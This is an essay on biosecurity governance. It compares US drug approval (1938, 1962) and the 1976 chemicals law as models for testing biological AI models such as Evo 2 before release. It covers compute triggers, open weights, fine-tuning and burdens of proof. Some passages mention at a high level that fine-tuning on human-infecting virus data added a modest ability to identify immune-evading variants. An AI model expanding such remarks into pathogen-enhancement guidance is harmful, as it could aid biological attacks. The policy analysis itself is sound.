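# Pre-market review of new chemicals and drugs as templates for testing biological AI models before release

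## Biological AI models and the proposals to test them before release

A biological AI model is an AI model trained largely on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or organisms. Biologists use these models to work out protein shapes, estimate the effects of mutations, and design vaccines, enzymes and medicines. The worry is that some of them could also help a person make a pathogen that spreads more easily or escapes a vaccine. Since 2023, a number of researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer gives others the model itself or access to it through a service.

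A group centred on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made an early and detailed proposal for testing biological AI models before release. In *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked national governments to make this testing compulsory for a narrow class of models. The United States already runs large systems for reviewing new drugs and new industrial chemicals before sale, and regulators in both have decades of experience with problems that reviewers of AI models would face.

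### What the models do

Many biological models are trained much as chatbots are, but on DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, and a protein is a string of twenty kinds of amino acid. During training, developers hide parts of a sequence, have the model predict them, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the model, also called weights) to reduce the error. The trained model assigns a higher probability to sequences that resemble those evolution has kept. A user can then compare the probabilities of a protein before and after a mutation, or have the model produce a new sequence.

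Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveys nearly a hundred models and sorts them by task. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Others, such as ProGen, generate new proteins to fit a structural or functional specification. General-purpose models have no single task, and users adapt them through fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on specialised data. These categories are loose, and researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict whether changing one amino acid disrupts a human protein. A developer's stated purpose is therefore weak evidence of how others will use a model. This complicates any comparison with drugs, which the FDA approves for a stated use.

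The abilities of these models have grown quickly. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe Evo 2, a genome model trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. But nobody has published an end-to-end AI design of a new human pathogen with laboratory validation. Chan and colleagues also warn that a novel sequence is not necessarily dangerous, since a pandemic agent would need to replicate in the right host, transmit, and get past immune defences. Policy authors reserve the term "capability of concern" for a model ability that could substantially help someone cause large-scale biological harm. Writing a viable phage genome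 probably falls short of that.

### Who builds them and how they release them

University groups and companies both build biological models, sometimes together. Bloomfield and colleagues found a US author on 58 percent of 59 publications about such models, compared with 19 percent for the United Kingdom and 14 percent each for China and Germany. Of the 20 models with the most training computation, all but two had a US author. An American rule would therefore cover much of the field as it stood in 2024, but not all of it. The largest model in Epoch AI's survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research. The field has also spread since then. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

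A developer with a finished model can publish only a paper, add the code, or release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and offer access, usually through an application programming interface (API), which returns results without handing over the model. Rivera (2025) points out in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, that once a model is open, its developer has no effective way to monitor or control its use.

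Most biological AI models are nevertheless released openly. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the models in its dataset had freely downloadable code and weights. In a more recent count cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5 percent of the tools that analysts classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

The explanation is partly scientific culture and partly money. An access service needs servers, software upkeep and someone to decide which users to trust, and Rivera doubts that academic groups would get funds or staff for any of it. An order to keep a model behind an API might therefore amount to a ban for a small laboratory, though a large company could comply. Closed release also makes a model harder for other scientists to evaluate. When AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* without its code, a group of researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had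 lacked access, and that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper evaluation.

### The voluntary commitments

Protein designers first tried to govern themselves. Their statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), is part of an initiative called Responsible AI x Biodesign and grew out of a safety summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design convened in October 2023. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries had signed it at launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold.

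The signatories accept ten commitments. They agree to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for hazardous sequences, to report concerning research practices, and to continuously evaluate their own software to "identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". They will release systems openly by default, but limit access to those that present "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

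The fifth commitment lists evaluation before release as one of the ways to carry it out, and signatories may choose the ways that suit them. This is weaker than the description by Bloomfield and colleagues, who say the signatories committed to evaluations before release. The text provides for no outside reviewer or penalty, and UW Medicine notes that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution.

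Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, who co-wrote the *Science* article, had signed the initiative as supporters. The article treats the commitments as important but insufficient, for three reasons: academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to evaluate the risk. Bloomfield and colleagues add that society does not rely on voluntary ethics alone to protect human research subjects or to keep live Ebola virus contained. The first two reasons are good arguments for an outside reviewer. The third is weaker, because an agency would initially lack a standard method too, and it is a separate question how far tests of biological models can fill that gap.

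There is also disagreement about where to place the checkpoint. The signatories favor DNA synthesis because no designed protein can do harm until someone makes it. Bloomfield and colleagues support mandatory screening of DNA orders but consider it insufficient, since no country legally required it in 2024 and a capable actor might get around it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. This only partly closes the legal gap, because the policy does not cover privately funded buyers.

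### The 2024 *Science* proposal

Under the proposal, Congress would give a federal agency authority over a narrow class of advanced biological models. The agency could require an independent biosafety and biosecurity evaluation of each model before release, and impose safety measures if needed. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say which agency it should be, but they ask that it design validated tests with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

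A model would come under review in either of two ways:

- **Compute trigger:** the developer used very large computational resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total measures how much computing went into training.
- **Data trigger:** the developer used less computation, but on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible. The example in the article is new data that link the genetic sequences of viruses to traits with the capacity for pandemic spread.

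All other models would be exempt. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that trying to control a very large part of AI research would likely do more harm than good. They would let regulators adjust the definition within limits, for instance to include models that run laboratory experiments on their own.

Evaluators would test whether a model could plausibly increase a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, or its ability to evade the immune system and medical countermeasures. Because making a dangerous pathogen for the test would be dangerous, they could use proxies, such as tasks with benign organisms. They would set thresholds in advance for what counts as a meaningful gain in capability. Officials would then decide, "with a presumption toward openness", whether to limit access or require an API. The proposal describes the models of 2024 as unlikely to pose substantial risk on these measures,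 but calls for early action because the ingredients of a more worrying model already existed or soon would.

The duty would apply regardless of who funds the developer. This would be a significant change, because American oversight of risky biology has relied heavily on grant conditions, which do not bind a company that pays for its own research. No such duty exists today. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI in the biological sciences, although members have introduced bills on parts of the subject.

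The precedents that Bloomfield and colleagues cite all concern the conduct of research. They cite the rules that protect human subjects and laboratory animals, and federal oversight of dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science work that could lead to both meaningful benefit and harm. They mention the FDA only because it requires the human trials behind a drug application to meet ethical standards. They do not propose drug approval as a template or mention the law on new chemicals, so a comparison with product review adds to their argument. The comparison is useful because released weights are more like a product than an experiment, in that they leave the laboratory and strangers use them.

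The compute trigger of 10^26 operations looks too high. It is more than 160 times the roughly 6 × 10^23 operations that Epoch AI estimated for training xTrimoPGLM-100B. No biological sequence model in the survey would have met it, so in practice the data trigger would have identified nearly all the models covered. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), submitted that December, lowered the center's recommended threshold for scrutiny of biological models to 10^23 operations. It kept a trigger for highly sensitive data and added one for models whose developers claim a capability of concern.

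Rivera objects to compute thresholds at any level. AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10^20. A threshold of 10^23 would cover AlphaFold 3 but not RFdiffusion, which used less than 1/400 of that amount, even though RFdiffusion could have the greater potential for harm. Rivera would define thresholds by capability, but grants that these need robust evaluation methods. The objection is strong against using compute as the only trigger, but weaker against using it as one simple filter among several, since a developer can count operations before anyone has agreed on a test.

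### Two existing systems of review

In 1938, Congress first required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it added proof of effectiveness. The maker pays for the studies and submits the results. It may not market the drug until the FDA has approved it for a stated use, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

A company must file a premanufacture notice with the EPA before it makes or imports a new chemical. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) created this requirement and gave the agency 90 days, which it can extend, to review the notice. The company must submit the safety data it has, but the law does not require a standard set of tests beforehand. Until 2016, a company could begin production if the EPA had not acted by the end of the review period. Amendments passed that year require the agency to make a finding on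 risk first.

Four features of these systems bear on any plan to review biological models:

- **Burden of proof:** who must produce the evidence, and who loses if it is inconclusive.
- **Review time:** how long the reviewer has, together with the default rule, which settles whether the product may go ahead or must wait when the deadline passes without a decision.
- **Confidentiality:** how the agency treats confidential business information, the material that a company asks it to keep from the public for commercial reasons.
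- **Research exemptions:** which small-scale or experimental work escapes some or all of the review.

Bloomfield and colleagues favor a presumption toward openness, which suggests that the agency would need grounds to restrict a model. This is closer to the chemicals law than to drug approval, but they do not say whether a developer could release a model if its tests were inconclusive. They want a "speedy review" but give no deadline or default rule. They do not discuss commercial secrets. They rely on the narrow triggers rather than a research exemption, and a university model that meets one of the triggers is treated the same as a company's.

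### An example model

In a fictitious case that illustrates these questions, a university group of twelve people trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion nucleotides from public genome databases. The group leaves out viruses that infect humans, as the developers of Evo 2 did, and plans to publish a paper, the code and open weights. The results below are worked illustrations, not research findings.

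A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being the unit of data that the model processes at one time. Two of the six go on computing a prediction and roughly four on working out how to adjust the parameters. With one nucleotide per token, the example model needs

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

For xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^23 operations, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

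The example model used about 1/1,200 of the compute needed to meet the compute trigger in the *Science* proposal. It does not meet the data trigger either, because anyone can obtain the training data. The agency would have no authority to evaluate the model, and the group could post the weights at any time.

Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), set interim reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies above a threshold had to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release a model. The White House (2025) notified Congress that an order of January 20, 2025, had revoked these requirements.

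If the order had remained in force, the example model would have been 16 percent below the biological threshold. Training on 2.4 trillion nucleotides instead of 2 trillion would have put it over the threshold. Even then, the university group might not have had to report it, because the duty applied to "companies", while the order's next clause, on large computing clusters, also named individuals and other organizations. Epoch AI found that the word "primarily" left another gap. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations could include every known protein sequence in its training data and still avoid both limits, as long as biology made up a minority of that data.

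Suppose that a company downloads the university's weights and fine-tunes them on 10 billion nucleotides of restricted data that link viral genomes to transmissibility. The extra training takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.5% of the original run. The total stays below 10^23, so the executive order would not have covered the company's version either. That version closely fits the data trigger, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify the "lower quantity" of computation that the trigger requires. A statute would have to set that quantity and say whether the university's original training counts towards it.

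Scientists have already done something similar with real models. Within weeks of Evo's release, other scientists had fine-tuned its open weights on a benign family of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study that fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of SARS-CoV-2. An agency that evaluated the university's model only in the form due for release could therefore miss capabilities that a competent user could add cheaply. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that oversight must account for fine-tuning after release, but they do not specify how much fine-tuning an evaluator should attempt.

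Another difficulty is that the company may never release its version. If only its own scientists use the model, a rule tied to release never takes effect, however sensitive the data. The chemicals law avoids this gap by requiring a premanufacture notice before a company makes a new chemical for commercial purposes, whether or not it ever sells any.

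## Drug approval from 1938: the maker must prove safety and effectiveness

Before 1938, the main federal protection was the 1906 Food and Drugs Act, which outlawed adulterated and misbranded drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The public outcry reshaped the drug provisions of the bill that became the 1938 law and led Congress to pass it, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*.

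### How the burden of proof moved

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) barred anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an effective application. The applicant had to submit full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. Officials had to refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, or if there was too little information to decide. The maker therefore had to prove safety from the start.

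However, an application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, and they could not postpone it beyond 180 days. A drug could therefore reach patients simply because nobody had objected in time. The workload made this a practical danger because companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

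Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined the FDA in August 1960, described the system in an oral history for the agency. About a dozen medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. On the fifty-ninth day after each application arrived, someone would check that a letter had gone out if there was cause for concern. Kelsey understood that a drug had once been cleared because the sixty days for review ran out.

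In September 1960 Kelsey's supervisors gave her what they took to be an easy case, a sleeping pill called thalidomide. Regulators in Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The American applicant, Merrell, submitted about thirty doctors' reports, many of them more like testimonials than scientific studies. Kelsey and her colleagues found gaps in the chemistry, the animal work and the human trials, and sent the application back as incomplete. Merrell added material and resubmitted it.

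Early in 1961 Kelsey read in the *British Medical Journal* that some long-term users had developed painful nerve damage. She asked what the drug might do to a fetus over nine months, but Merrell had data only on late pregnancy. Kelsey had no sign of birth defects at that point. She said in the FDA interview that her objections were largely theoretical and that her basic concern was that "there was no evidence that it was safe". That November the German maker withdrew the drug after reports linked it to babies with missing or malformed limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

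If the FDA had needed to prove in 1961 that thalidomide was harmful, it would have lost. The case therefore supports putting the burden of proof on the maker, but it also showed that the law left large gaps. Merrell had already supplied the unapproved drug to more than 1,000 physicians, supposedly for research, and the FDA later linked ten American cases of limb defects to those supplies.

Congress was already looking at drug law for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959, and a major theme was that companies were selling drugs of dubious benefit at unusually high prices, as Peltzman (1973) recounts in an economic study of the law that followed. That law, U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, made three changes to the burden of proof:

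- **Approval had to be affirmative.** Within 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, the FDA had to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If the agency did nothing, the drug stayed off the market.
- **The maker had to prove effectiveness as well as safety.** It needed "substantial evidence", which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug would work as claimed.
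- **The burden stayed with the maker after approval.** Under the 1938 law, officials could suspend a drug on safety grounds only if new experience or tests showed it to be unsafe. From 1962 they also had to withdraw approval if new evidence meant that the drug was no longer *shown to be safe*.

The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs already on sale. In a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, a company had sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, under earlier applications. It submitted no adequate and well-controlled investigations to support its claims, and the FDA withdrew the approvals without having to show that the products were ineffective.

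### A new drug application, step by step

A company tests a compound on animals first. In the FDA interview, Kelsey said that researchers in her time gave single doses to find the amount that killed half the animals. They also gave long courses at several doses, including one high enough to do harm, so that doctors would know which organs to watch. The company sends its animal results to the FDA before it tests the drug on people under a research exemption.

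Human trials come in three phases. Phase I tests basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in people who have it, according to *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, credit the 1962 amendments with laying the groundwork for this sequence.

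The trials also need a control, such as a group of patients who take a placebo. Its purpose is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, including natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*).

The company then assembles its application. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, a list of the drug's components, its composition, the manufacturing methods and controls, any samples the FDA asks for, and the proposed label. Merrell's thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city phone book. By the time of Kelsey's interview, applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes.

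The proposed label determines what the company has to prove. Reviewers judge safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use that the label prescribes, recommends or suggests, and they must refuse a drug whose label is false or misleading. The statute now lets the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial if other evidence confirms the result. It also requires a structured comparison of benefits and risks, though Congress added that this does not change the criteria for approval. A company whose application is refused can appeal to a federal court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

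After approval, the company must keep records and report what it learns from patients, and the FDA can require further trials, sometimes called Phase IV. The agency can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a plan of safety measures such as limits on who may dispense the drug. If evidence suggests that a drug is unsafe or ineffective, the FDA can withdraw approval after offering a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately.

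These later powers are harder to use than the power to refuse approval in the first place. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market. In Kelsey's day, withdrawing an approval was so tedious that reviewers tried to settle every problem beforehand, and recovering thalidomide meant tracing each physician who had received it.

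### Why refusing entry produces evidence

A drug trial costs a company money and may produce a result that ruins the product. If the result is good, rivals can learn from it for free. Companies that could sell drugs without trials would therefore run fewer trials than patients would want, and nobody else has much reason to pay for a study of another firm's drug.

Carpenter defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a regulator's power to veto a product's sale based on the data. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would, so the company has a reason to experiment more. The company also has a reason to behave well, because patents make its newest drugs the most profitable and it will soon apply for approval again. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for the broader argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until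 an agency gave companies a motive to find out.

Peltzman estimated that, under the extra evidence requirements introduced in 1962, patients lost far more in benefits from effective new drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, with a net effect like a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. He was mainly criticizing the effectiveness rule, so his estimate is not evidence against safety testing itself. Regulators can easily overlook these lost benefits, because when a useful product never appears, there are no identifiable victims to complain.

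For biological models, the incentive would probably work well on a company that expects to release several of them. It would be weaker for the twelve-person university group behind the example model, which has no sales to protect and is rewarded for publishing. If the dossier were expensive, the group might abandon the release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recognizes that high compliance costs favor large companies, and suggests lighter requirements for smaller developers with fewer users. That makes sense for many products, but not for biological models, because a small group can train a capable one and a single determined user could do serious harm with it. Publicly funding the tests would be a better way to help small developers than lowering the standard.

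### What the developer would file

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes an approval gate for foundation models, meaning general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and would put the burden of proof on their developers. It lists biosecurity among the misuse risks. Extending the idea to a specialized biological model takes some further reasoning, and the filings and figures below are worked illustrations. A drug-style law would require something like this from the university group:

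| Part of a drug application | Counterpart for the example model |
|---|---|
| Reports of safety and effectiveness studies | Tests for capabilities of concern and of performance on the stated uses |
| Components and composition | Training data, with evidence that the group left out viruses that infect humans |
| Manufacturing methods and controls | Training code, data filters and security of the weights |
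| Samples | A copy of the weights for the agency's own tests |
| Proposed label | Intended uses and the planned form of release |

Most of this would take little extra work, since a careful group already has the records, but the tests for capabilities of concern would take much more.

Another problem is that the label would not restrict what people do with downloaded weights. Suppose the group asks for approval to predict the effects of mutations in bacteria and crop plants. Anyone who downloads the weights could use them to design something else, and the model would work just as well. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, but they examine the patient and can lose their license, whereas no such professional oversees the use of downloaded weights.

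Approval for a stated use could still be enforced if the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through an access service. The service can refuse certain sequences, limit the number of designs and check who its users are, so the agency could approve "mutation effects in bacteria and crop plants" and expect the service to enforce that limit. The agency could also approve a finished product, such as an enzyme-design program that returns results only for industrial enzymes. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style review fits best with finished products, which a reviewer can check against a definite purpose. For open weights, the agency should review the model for every use that a competent person could make of it.

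Under the U.S. Code, a drug applicant can rely on studies that someone else conducted, subject to conditions that include patent certifications. The company that fine-tunes the university's weights on restricted viral data could likewise file its own application, cite the university's tests where they still apply, and add tests of its own version. The university's results would be weak evidence about whether the fine-tuned model is dangerous, however, because the concern comes from the new data.

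### Misuse and the proof of a negative

A drug's toxicity at the prescribed dose depends on the molecule and the human body. The patient takes the drug as directed, no one is trying to cause harm, and the person at risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit. Misuse of a biological model depends instead on the intention of a person who ignores the instructions, looks for the most dangerous use, and may harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk.

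Misuse comes up in drug review, but it is seldom the main question. In April 1961 Merrell argued for its application by saying that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates because a person could hardly commit suicide with it. Kelsey granted in the FDA interview that there was some truth in this, but she did not think it outweighed what was unknown about ordinary use. A reviewer of biological models would have to reverse these priorities and focus most on users who intend harm.

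It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a test can miss one if the evaluators prompt the model badly. The FDA faced a similar problem with thalidomide. Animals showed no ill effects from large oral doses, but they absorbed the drug very poorly, and the FDA's pharmacologist questioned whether that explained the result.

A drug keeps the same composition after approval, but users can fine-tune a model after its release. They may also have better methods than the evaluators had, or other software to combine with the model. Evaluators can test only the modifications they think of and have the budget for, and no finite set of tests can cover every possible modification.

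Supporters of a drug-style burden of proof have a good reply to this. Drug law does not demand certainty either. It asks for tests by all methods that are reasonably applicable and for evidence that would persuade qualified experts, and the evidence is statistical. If a side effect has a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a harm does not occur in any of a trial's *n* patients, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate *p* is about 3/*n*. For example, if none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Regulators approve drugs on evidence like this and keep monitoring them afterward, because a trial can miss rarer harms.

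The reply is right that a developer should not have to prove misuse is impossible. But the calculation works only if the patients in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug. A developer could run 3,000 randomly chosen design tasks, find nothing dangerous, and still learn very little about what a user could find by deliberately searching for a rare dangerous output.

A better test would sample people instead of tasks. Suppose 30 skilled teams each spend a month trying to use the example model for a difficult but harmless proxy task, and all of them fail. If they are representative of capable attackers, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is 9.5 percent. A second set of teams would work without the model as a control group, because if some teams with the model succeed, their skill might be the reason. Drug law accepts this kind of evidence, but the test would be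 expensive, and an upper limit of 9.5 percent is still high when the possible harm is a pandemic.

### Three standards of proof

The standard that Congress writes into the law determines what the university group must show. The least demanding option is that *agreed tests find no capability of concern*. The group would know in advance what to do and when it had finished, and the agency could publish the methods. The 1938 law similarly ties the drug maker's duty to reasonably applicable tests, but it also requires results that show safety. Developers may pass a fixed list of tests that misses the danger that matters. Kelsey asked about pregnancy because of recent findings on other drugs, and an agency reviewing models would need the same freedom to ask for another test.

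Congress could instead require that *the risk be acceptably low with safeguards in place*. The agency would then judge the model together with its form of release, much as the FDA can restrict how pharmacies dispense a dangerous drug. The example model might pass if offered through a service that vets users and forbids fine-tuning, but fail if released as open weights. This gives the agency an option between approval and a ban. The difficulty is deciding what "acceptably low" means and estimating how often people will try to get around the safeguards.

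The third possibility, that *benefits exceed risks*, is closest to how the FDA weighs a new drug. The AI Now Institute favors judging safety and efficacy together for AI products, since the public cannot weigh a risk against a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. But a trial can measure a drug's benefits and common harms in the same patients. The university group could show that its model predicts mutations well, but not how many vaccines or better crops will result over ten years.

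The risk side is worse. Suppose that releasing the example model is worth $200 million to science and industry, and that a pandemic it made possible would cost $1 trillion. Release would be worthwhile only if the chance of causing that pandemic were below

$200 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The 30-team test puts an upper limit of 9.5 percent on the chance that one attempt succeeds. To get below 1 in 5,000, the group would also have to show that the chance of any capable attacker trying was below about 0.2 percent, even if no attacker tried more than once. A university has no way to know that, because no developer can count the people who want to start a pandemic the way a drug company can count the patients who take its pills. If the law required developers to meet this burden literally, almost no capable model could pass.

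A workable law would probably start with agreed tests and consider safeguards only for models that fail them or give unclear results. The agency could consider a model's benefits when choosing among safeguards, without making every developer prove social value in advance. This would keep costs down for ordinary models and focus the work on the few that need it.

Withdrawal would still be a weak safeguard for models with openly released weights. The FDA could visit more than 1,000 physicians and collect their thalidomide, and the tablets that patients had already swallowed could not be used again. Downloaded weights can be copied without limit, so an agency that changed its mind a month later could do little more than stop further official downloads. Because open release is so hard to reverse, the case for making the developer wait until someone has reached a decision is stronger than it is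 with drugs.

The law would still have to settle which side loses when test results are unclear. Suppose evaluators find nothing of concern in the university's original model, but a fine-tuned copy shows a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of a virus, and experts disagree about whether that would help an attacker. Under the drug rule, the university could not post the weights, because it would not have proved that the model is safe. If the agency had to prove that the model was dangerous, the university could post them on the same evidence.

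## Chemical notices from 1976: the agency must find the risk

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, it put the burden of proof for industrial chemicals on the agency. For almost four decades, a new chemical could reach the market without anyone having tested it or decided that it was safe. ELR's *Toxic Substances Control Act* outlines the current law, which requires the agency to make a finding on every notice.

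### Why Congress chose notice over approval

The first draft of the law was closer to drug approval. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021), a history of the Act, describes a bill that President Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality circulated in December 1970. About 60,000 chemicals were already on the market, and companies added roughly 1,000 a year. The draft would have required companies to show first that a new chemical met the EPA's test standards for health and the environment. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce, which represented industry's interests, removed this requirement before the bill went to Congress in February 1971.

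Senator William Spong tried to restore it with an amendment requiring the EPA to write standard tests for effects such as cancer and mutations, and requiring manufacturers to run them and obtain the agency's authorization before production. Boyd Shaffer of the Manufacturing Chemists Association objected that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000, which would drive smaller companies out of innovation. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's council, said that clearing every chemical in advance would put a heavy burden on the EPA. His concern was reasonable, since the FDA had struggled to keep up with about half as many drug applications a year.

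The Senate passed a bill with Spong's requirement in 1972, the House passed one without it, and negotiators could not reconcile them. The next Congress failed in the same way. In July 1975, news broke that the pesticide Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at a factory in Virginia, and pressure for a law returned.

By then the cost argument had also weakened. Bruce Ames, a scientist at Berkeley, had developed a test that uses salmonella bacteria to show whether a chemical causes mutations, a warning sign for cancer. The test was far quicker and cheaper than an animal study. *From Microbes to Men* (1976), a law journal article, predicted that such advances would make the new Act easier and cheaper to apply.

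The Act that President Ford signed in October 1976 did not routinely require companies to run the Ames test or any other. Industry representatives said afterwards that they had accepted advance notice in exchange for lighter reporting duties. In his *Statement on Signing the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), Ford called the bill strong and said it would not overburden the EPA or the industry. Train, who by then ran the EPA, praised the law as "preventive medicine" in an agency press release, *Train Sees New Toxic Substances Law as "Preventive Medicine"* (1976).

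### A premanufacture notice, step by step

The text of US Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) opens with a policy that manufacturers should be responsible for developing adequate data on their chemicals. The procedure for new chemicals did little to carry this out:

1. The company checked whether its chemical was on the EPA's inventory of existing chemicals. If it was, the company did not need to file a notice.
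2. If the chemical was new, the company filed a notice at least 90 days before manufacture. It gave the chemical's identity, intended uses, expected production volume, byproducts, likely exposure of workers and method of disposal, and could ask the EPA to keep commercial secrets confidential.
3. The company attached any health or environmental test results that it already had, and described other data that it knew of or could reasonably find. It did not have to run new tests unless the EPA had already issued a rule requiring them for that chemical or its class.
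4. The EPA assessed the chemical, and could extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause.
5. If the EPA took no action, the company could begin production. It then told the agency that it had started, and the EPA added the chemical to the inventory.

When the EPA lacked the data to evaluate a chemical, it could restrict the chemical while it waited for better data, but only if it also found either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies would make it in substantial quantities with substantial exposure of people or the environment. The agency had to propose any such order at least 45 days before the review period ended, which left it at most 45 days to reach a conclusion in an ordinary 90-day review. If the company filed objections, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction or drop the matter.

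Most notices arrived without test results, so the agency's scientists predicted a new chemical's properties from those of already tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure. This is known as structure–activity analysis. They combined the result with the company's estimates of volume, use and exposure, and sent about 20 percent of notices on to a full review.

The EPA's models predicted some effects better than others. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a 2001 study of various polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries. In that study, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA officials told GAO that their methods tend towards false alarms, which is the safer kind of error, but they based this on limited validation studies.

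### Why companies did not test

GAO reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. Most had no test data of any type. GAO attributed this to the cost of testing. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year.

Cost alone cannot explain why so few notices included mutation data. A bacterial mutation test cost only $1,000 to $2,000 in 1983, according to evidence from the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that Creager quotes. Yet only 17 percent of notices included mutation data. More than 90 percent had the required details on identity, volume, uses and exposure, so companies could fill in the form.

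The better explanation is that companies had more to lose than to gain from testing. They could start production after 90 days without a good result, but a bad result had to go into the notice, where it might give the EPA the finding it needed to demand more expensive tests. The legal scholar Kevin Gaynor pointed this out in 1977, before the EPA had received any notices.

Some rough figures show how strong the incentive was. Suppose that a bacterial test costs $2,000, that 20 percent of commercial chemicals test positive, and that each positive result leads to $200,000 of animal studies. The expected cost of running the test is

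$2,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $42,000.

Almost all of that comes from learning the result, and a company that never runs the test pays nothing. The 20 percent figure comes from a study that Creager cites, but the calculation assumes that the EPA acted on every positive result, and it did not. Companies also had other reasons to test, such as protecting their own workers. A Union Carbide representative told the Senate in 1983 that companies were testing more than before, though the results seldom appeared in notices.

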